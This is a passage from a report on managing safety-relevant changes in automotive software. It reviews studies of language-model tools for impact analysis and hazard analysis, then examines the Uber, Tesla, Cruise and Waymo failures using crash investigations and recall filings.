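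In *DRILS*, Etezadi, Darif and colleagues (2026), including two co-authors from General Motors, tested a more elaborate method on three automotive systems. A language model first makes each requirement understandable on its own. For example, it changes "disabling the system" to "disabling the Traffic Jam Assist system" and adds a few notes on what that system does. The tool groups similar requirements, and two models independently propose which ones the change affects, giving a reason and a confidence score for each. Another model compares the proposals and produces the final list.

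DRILS achieved an average recall of 87.1% and a precision of 76.3%. For every 100 affected requirements, an engineer would get a list of about 114, of which 87 would be correct and 27 would be false alarms. The other 13 affected requirements would be missing from the list. The tool from 2025, tested on the same three systems, had a precision of 41% and a lower recall than DRILS, although it had reached 95.8% on its own test data. A company should therefore test such a tool on its own past changes before relying on a published figure.

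Etezadi and colleagues also removed parts of their method to see what each contributed. Recall fell from 87% to 71% without the reasons, confidence scores and other supporting details, and the F1 score fell from 81% to 77% without a graph of the dependencies between requirements. Recorded links therefore remain useful even when a language model analyzes the requirements. However, DRILS searches a list of requirements, so it would miss an assumption that appears only in the remarks column of a HARA.

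*Hybrid Source Code Change Impact Analysis* (2026) describes a method in which a conventional program lists all the code connected to a change, and language models then remove what they classify as irrelevant. This improved precision in every experiment, but the models also removed some code that the change affected. Dividing the work among three specialised models recovered part of the loss, yet even the best version missed many affected pieces of code. The selective tool that dropped the backup controller had a similar result. A cautious team could use the models to sort the list instead of shortening it, so that engineers see the code most likely to be affected first and can still check the rest.

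### Language models that draft a hazard analysis

If a change affects the HARA, engineers have to revise it, which can take weeks to months, according to researchers at Volvo Cars. Nouri built a prototype that divides the HARA into smaller tasks and gives each task to a language model with separate instructions. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the results. After improvements, four experts at a carmaker tried the prototype on an internal function that already had a HARA, so they could compare the prototype's HARA with the existing one.

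The experts found the tool useful but insisted that people review everything it produces. Some of its safety requirements were irrelevant or wrongly worded, and the models misinterpreted specialist terms and processed diagrams poorly. Nouri also warns against testing on well-known functions such as automatic emergency braking, because a model's training data may include published analyses of them. Using an internal function avoided that problem, but expert opinions on a few functions are not enough to calculate an error rate.

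In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,000 HARA cases from industrial projects, all concerning a vehicle that accelerates or applies drive force unintentionally. Functional safety engineers had rated each case, and two reviewers checked every rating. The reviewers agreed about 90% of the time, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The researchers then gave 1,000 of the cases to nine language models, including GPT-5.5.

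The models were good at identifying who was in danger but poor at rating the danger. The best average F1 score for the ASIL was 0.261 out of 1. This average gives rare ASILs the same weight as common ones, so a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. Controllability was especially difficult, with a best score of 0.216. The descriptions of how a fault leads to harm were also weaker than they sounded. The best model's account of the hazardous event scored 0.200 out of 1 when compared with the engineers' version.

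The most dangerous mistake is to rate an event "QM" when engineers gave it an ASIL. Overall, the nine models did this in 14.9% of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C. The share rose to 41.0% when the researchers asked the models to write out their reasoning first. Longer explanations might make an engineer trust the answer more, but in this test they came with more missed hazards.

Wu and colleagues studied only one type of malfunction, and newer models may score better. But the models' weakness at rating controllability matters for change management because that rating contains the assumptions about people. A model cannot detect that a thirty-second driver-monitoring limit undermines a C1 rating without assessing what a distracted driver can still do. An engineer who uses a model's draft should therefore check the controllability ratings first, starting with the events rated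 QM.

### Safety work in the software pipeline

Most of these tools need machine-readable safety documents, which many companies do not have. Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner (2025) argue in *Safety Factories* that companies should create these documents and handle safety work the way modern software teams handle code. These teams keep code, tests and settings in one place, record every edit and check each new version automatically. Safety engineers often work in separate tools, produce text documents to satisfy an assessor and keep everything consistent by hand.

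In a safety factory, the HARA, the safety requirements and the safety case would be in the same repository as the code, with each piece of information stored only once. Whenever a developer changed something, a "safety build" would run beside the normal software build and check whether the safety case still matched the system and had enough evidence. The links would have to be detailed enough to catch the effects of a change without raising too many false alarms. Teams could temporarily tolerate known gaps as long as the gaps stayed visible.

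For the motorway pilot, a safety build could contain the stopping-distance formula. A developer who raised the speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h would get an error within minutes, because the car would need 127 m to stop and assumption A-12 gives a detection range of 80 m. Nobody would have to remember that the speed limit and the detection range were connected. The repository would also record who changed the assumption, who reviewed it and which request led to the change, so an engineer could reconstruct the state of the project years later.

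The main objection is that an automated check can't determine whether an assumption is true. The safety build compares 127 m with 80 m because somebody entered 80 m. If dirt reduces the real range to 60 m, both numbers in the repository stay the same and the build still passes at the old speed. Passed checks may even discourage people from asking whether the assumption is still true.

The build can also include data from the fleet, such as the measured detection range, which helps to check assumptions that sensors can measure. People must still decide which data would prove an assumption wrong and notice the assumptions that nobody has written down. Cârlan, Ratiu and Wagner keep manual reviews only as a complement to automated checks. That makes sense for checking consistency between documents, but manual reviews should be the main way to check whether an assumption is true. Engineers would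 do well to use the time they save on checking links for those reviews.

*Safety Factories* is a manifesto and reports no trial. It was written by employees of the certification company TÜV SÜD, the car software company CARIAD and Edge Case, which is developing a safety case platform on the same principles. They know the problem from practice, and at least one of their employers would benefit if the idea were widely adopted.

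Fraunhofer IESE, which built the change-impact tool for Bosch, is involved in two projects to develop this kind of automation further. One is AI4SDV, which idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) announced on 28 October. Its more than 50 partners intend to build AI tools for vehicle software, including support for impact analysis and for links between safety cases and other documents. In the long term, they expect AI to support up to 80% of engineering tasks, and they want to cut errors in the first complete versions of functions by more than 30%.

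idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Accelerates Safe and Secure Software Updates for Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) then announced Mod2SDV on 2 December. The project's partners want to determine automatically which safety evidence remains valid after a software change and which tests a team has to repeat, partly in simulation. Neither announcement contains results or sets a target for missed effects. Such a target would be worth adding, because an AI tool could support 80% of engineering tasks and still miss a change's effect on the backup controller.

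## What crash investigations and recalls show

On public roads, unlike in a tool test, nobody has a list of the effects of a change to find. A missed effect may be discovered only when a vehicle does something wrong, and the evidence then appears in official records. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates accidents in depth without assigning blame. Recall filings are much shorter than NTSB reports. A manufacturer that recalls vehicles or software sends NHTSA a Part 573 report, a form that covers the defect, the remedy and the events that led to the decision. Manufacturers also file these forms for defects they have already fixed over the air.

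### Uber's test vehicle in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, outside a crosswalk. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own automated driving system (ADS), which was still under development. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the fullest account of the decisions behind the crash.

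The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 m away. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and discarded her previous positions at each switch, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not designed the software to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only if it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

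The ADS detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed it to withhold braking for the next second, during which the car travelled about 19 m. The ADS would then brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It no longer could, so the ADS sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. The operator started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

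Three of Uber's decisions had removed or weakened a layer of protection:

| Decision | Uber's reason | Correction after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back emergency braking for one second | To avoid hard braking after false alarms | Brake at once, even if only to reduce the impact |
| Switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking while the ADS drives | The two systems' radars could interfere, and the brakes could not rank competing commands | Keep Volvo's system on, with Uber's radars on another frequency and rules for priority |
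| Use one operator instead of two | A new tablet made note-taking easier, and Uber could run more vehicles | Two operators, with a camera that detects when the driver looks away |

All three decisions depended on an attentive operator seeing the danger and reacting in time. NTSB investigators concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start responding and prevent the crash. But the operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving.

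Uber already had evidence against this assumption. Between April 2017 and February 2018, its managers checked recordings from cameras inside the cars and caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy. They retrained nine and dismissed nine. They checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a problem, so more operators may have broken the policy.

Uber also knew that pedestrians cross away from crosswalks. Its instructors prepared operators for such crossings, operators said they saw them routinely, and the fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times. After the crash, engineers changed the software so that it could predict such a crossing and would keep an object's track when the object's classification changes. In Uber's simulation, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

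The move from two operators to one in autumn 2017 is the hardest of these changes for a change process to catch. Uber described it as an operational decision, so a company that requires change requests only for hardware and software would have no request to analyse. The second operator's job was to record unusual events on a laptop, and a tablet that simplified this work looked like an adequate replacement. But NTSB investigators pointed out that the second operator could also spot a hazard and remind the driver to pay attention. The remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet.

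Switching off Volvo's braking, by contrast, was a technical change whose effect engineers could test. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, found on a closed course that a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber solved the radar and priority problems before it resumed testing nine months after the crash.

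### Tesla's false braking after an update

Tesla's October 2021 recall concerned driver assistance, not an ADS, so the driver was responsible for watching the road throughout. Late on 23 October, Tesla released new software to customers with early access to a test version of "Full Self-Driving". Tesla describes what followed in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 21V-846* (2021).

The release introduced a communication fault between two computer chips. The fault appeared when a car woke from a standby mode in which one chip had been asleep. The neural networks that process video on that chip then ran less consistently and could calculate a negative speed for another vehicle. This could trigger a false collision warning or make the car brake unnecessarily, which increased the risk that a following vehicle would hit it.

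The underlying assumption, which Tesla does not state, was in effect that the networks would run equally steadily whichever mode the car woke from. An analyst looking for changes to the emergency-braking function might have found none, because the cause was in how two chips exchanged data.

Customers began to report false braking on Sunday morning. Within hours, Tesla cancelled the update for cars that had not installed it. On affected cars, it disabled the warnings and emergency braking, restored earlier software, or did both. Engineers reproduced the fault and wrote a correction by that evening, tested it overnight and began sending it out on Monday morning. On Tuesday, Tesla decided to recall 11,728 vehicles. It had received 39 reports that might relate to the fault and knew of no crashes or injuries.

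Disabling emergency braking was itself a safety-relevant change. It removed the risk of false braking but left drivers without emergency braking when they needed it. That seems a reasonable trade-off for a day or so in cars with responsible drivers. But a company that makes such a decision within hours has no time for a new HARA and must rely on analysis it has already done.

Tesla's customers alerted it to cars braking for no reason. A driverless car may have nobody on board to report this, so the operator has to detect such events from the car's data.

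### Cruise's pull-over manoeuvre

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked hard but also hit her. It stopped, then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 m at 12 km/h, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

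In its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), Cruise explains that one part of its software detected collisions and selected the car's response based on who was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. In many cases, the car would pull over to get out of traffic. In this crash, the software classified the impact as a side collision and directed the car to pull over when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over was safe only if the classification was right and nobody was under the car.

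Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found other missed opportunities to prevent the dragging. A camera on the left side showed the woman's feet and lower legs until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify or track her. The car also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

Cruise's filing does not identify a release or other change that introduced the problem. The recall covers software from a two-year period that began in October 2021, so the assumption may have been false from the start. A process that begins with a change request would not have prompted anyone to re-examine it.

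Road testing was also unlikely to expose the problem. Cruise estimated that a collision of this type, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher rate, a fleet that drove a million miles would have had slightly less than a one in ten chance of such a collision. Engineers would have been more likely to find the problem by considering where the injured person might be during each of the vehicle's responses to a collision.

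Cruise spent three weeks reviewing past driving data and running simulations. It then updated the software so that the car would have stayed still in the same situation, and recalled all 950 affected systems. By then, its driverless cars were off the road. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) had suspended its permits on 24 October, partly because, according to the DMV, Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

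### Waymo and the school buses

The robotaxi company Waymo recalled 3,067 automated driving systems in December 2025 because its cars could drive past stopped school buses. The cars would slow or stop for a bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then continue too early. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo told NHTSA that the cause was an interaction between an old feature and a new release.

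An older feature in Waymo's software kept cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. If the software calculated that the car was in the way, the car could move. The release of 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so the car drove on. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

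Waymo recorded the first known event on 22 September, about a week after deploying the release widely. In October, engineers investigated an increase in such events and found the interaction that caused them. Waymo installed a correction on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first event. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions linked to the behaviour.

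NHTSA opened an investigation in October after a media report about one incident, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). A school district asked Waymo to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times until the company could ensure that its cars would obey the law. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, defended the company's safety record but acknowledged that "our behavior should be better" in such situations.

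### The question that might have exposed the assumption

The following impact-analysis question is a reconstruction based on the recall filing, not a quotation from Waymo's internal records:

*This release changes how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. Which driving decisions use those predictions, and could a different prediction make a car move while it is waiting for a school bus?*

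An analyst could have answered it by following the links from the changed component. These steps are also part of the reconstruction:

| Artefact | What the analyst would find |
|---|---|
| Prediction method | Changed in the release |
| Check for blocking a priority vehicle | Same feature, but its input has changed |
| Decision to move out of the way | Could now occur beside a stopped school bus |
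| Requirement to wait for a school bus | Could fail, so the team must test it again |

The team could then have replayed recorded encounters with school buses, using the old and new predictions, and looked for any case in which the vehicle set off early only with the new ones. A test of prediction accuracy alone might have missed the problem, because the new method could be more accurate on average and still be wrong about a few stopped buses.

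Waymo may have asked a similar question but run tests that did not include the relevant situation. The filing does not describe the impact analysis for the August release.

Besides repairing the prediction, Waymo changed the software so that it no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over waiting for a school bus. Safety had depended on the assumption that the software would never wrongly conclude that a waiting car was blocking a priority vehicle, and the correction replaced that assumption with a rule that engineers can test.

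The NTSB opened an investigation into incidents with school buses in Austin, Texas, including two on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the correction had reached all affected cars. These incidents may have had a different cause.

### Waymo's flooded roads and freeway construction zones

In another case, Waymo first corrected a false assumption by narrowing the ODD. On 20 April 2026, one of its unoccupied cars detected possibly impassable floodwater on a road with a 64 km/h speed limit, slowed down, but drove on. The design had relied on the assumption that slowing was an adequate response to such water on faster roads. The same day, Waymo restricted operations through weather-related controls and map changes to keep cars away from areas when the risk of flooding was high. It was still developing the final remedy when it submitted NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026*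 (2026) in May. The interim measure also depended on an assumption, that Waymo could predict where and when roads would flood.

Freeway construction zones were harder to handle. Waymo had opened driverless freeway rides to the public in November 2025, which exposed passengers to closed ramps, cones and road workers beside fast traffic. In the table below, the events up to June 2026 come from NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and those in November come from Walford's *No Mo' Waymo on California Freeways CA DMV Bans Waymo Fwy Driving* (2026).

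| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| From 20 April | Waymo restricts freeway driving until it has improved how it handles closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| 19 May | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
| 16 to 29 June | Waymo updates all driverless cars and starts to resume freeway driving on 25 June |
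| 5 November | Three cars enter an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame |
| 6 November | A car encounters highway patrol vehicles that are slowing traffic on Interstate 280 |
| 11 November | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways in the state |

Walford cites a report that rides resumed in late July, not June. Both dates could be right if Waymo first drove without paying passengers, but the filing is the better source for when its cars returned to freeways.

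Waymo said that in the May events its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. The June update improved recognition, changed the priorities and made cars slow down if they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help.

Pulling over after a collision, making way for a bus and avoiding a hazard on the freeway are all sensible actions, but in the Cruise and Waymo failures each became dangerous when the software prioritized it over something more important. A link from each requirement to its parent would not reveal such a conflict. Engineers would also need to link requirements that can conflict and record which one takes priority and why.

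The DMV's order took effect on 11 November and became public on 17 November. It applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The DMV called the freeway operations an "imminent hazard to public safety". Its spokesperson, Jonathan Groveman, attributed the hazard to repeated entries into active construction zones and also cited the events of 18 May.

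Waymo replied that the recent construction-zone incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions. It said it was working with the DMV to resume service, and it paused freeway driving in its other markets while it reviewed its performance. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five areas where Waymo had offered freeway driving: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets. The restriction was still in force as of 18 November. The DMV will lift it once Waymo shows that it has corrected the problems.

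The November incidents happened just over four months after every affected car had received the June update. Neither the DMV's statement nor Waymo's, as Walford reports them, gives a technical cause, so the cars may have failed in the same way as in May or in a new way. Either way, a safety case that cited the June update as sufficient evidence for driving near construction zones would need reopening.

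### How many of these failures began with a change

The records identify a change to the vehicle or its operation in only some of these cases:

| Case | Change before the failure | Could a change request have prompted an analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| Uber's second operator | One operator instead of two | Yes, if the process covered staffing |
| Uber's factory braking | Volvo's system switched off during automated driving | Yes |
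| Uber's pedestrian prediction | None identified | No |
| Tesla's false braking | New software release | Yes |
| Cruise's pull-over | None identified | No |
| Waymo's school buses | New prediction method | Yes, if the analyst followed the links to the older feature |
| Waymo's flooded roads | None identified | No |
| Waymo's construction zones | Freeway service opened to the public | Yes, as a wider ODD |

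A company has to use hazard analysis or fleet monitoring to find an assumption that was wrong from the start. Waymo, for example, monitored its fleet by counting cars that passed school buses, although citations continued until mid-November.

The proportions in the table mean little, because these are well-known cases and not a random sample.

### What the public records leave out

Companies rarely publish their change requests, impact analyses or rejected alternatives. The recall form has a field for the cause of the defect, but Waymo left it empty in its filings on school buses, floods and construction zones, and Cruise's form has "NR", for "not reported". Waymo explained the school-bus interaction elsewhere on the form, but not why it had changed the prediction method or who had judged the change safe. NTSB investigators can obtain much more, including vehicle data and interviews, but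 they examine few crashes this closely.

Investigations commissioned by companies also need careful reading. Cruise published a report on its dealings with regulators, written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and its owner, General Motors. The report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but contains nothing about internal discussions at General Motors.

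Recall records do not include successful changes, and the public does not hear about bad interactions that a company finds and fixes before release. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate what share of changes went wrong, or whether companies that record their assumptions have fewer failures. A company that monitors carefully may even file more recalls because it finds more defects.

Whether a problem becomes a recall also depends on a judgement about safety. Waymo's safety board decided to recall the school-bus software on 2 December, two weeks after every car had received the correction. The board had considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses. If it had decided differently, the public might not have the detailed chronology. Recall reports can also appear long after the software has changed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted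 in May 2025, covers software that predates a November 2024 release.

Early filings can be incomplete. Tesla's first filing, which NHTSA also published, listed 11,704 vehicles instead of 11,728 and omitted the number of customer reports. Waymo's first filing on construction zones, in the 17 June version that NHTSA published, described the remedy only in general terms. Comparing versions is useful because the later one may contain important details.

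It is fairer to judge a company's safety assumptions by what it knew at the time, because hindsight makes flaws look more obvious than they were. Before the Cruise crash, whether someone might be under the car would have been one of thousands of possible questions, many about events that never happened. Uber had dismissed operators for using phones and trained others to expect pedestrians away from crossings, so it had reason to question its assumptions at the time. Cruise's filing contains no comparable earlier warning. Waymo had seen cars enter construction zones in April and May, which makes the November incidents harder to excuse as unforeseeable, although their exact cause may have been new.

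These companies may not have applied ISO 26262 to the functions that failed. US law does not require it, and the Tesla, Cruise and Waymo filings on these defects do not mention it. Tesla's communication fault is the closest to the malfunctions that the standard covers. Uber's failure to provide for people crossing outside crosswalks was a design limitation, which falls under ISO 21448. Most of Waymo's problems probably were design limitations too. The cases are evidence of how assumptions fail on the road, but they cannot show whether following ISO 26262's change-management rules would have prevented the failures.
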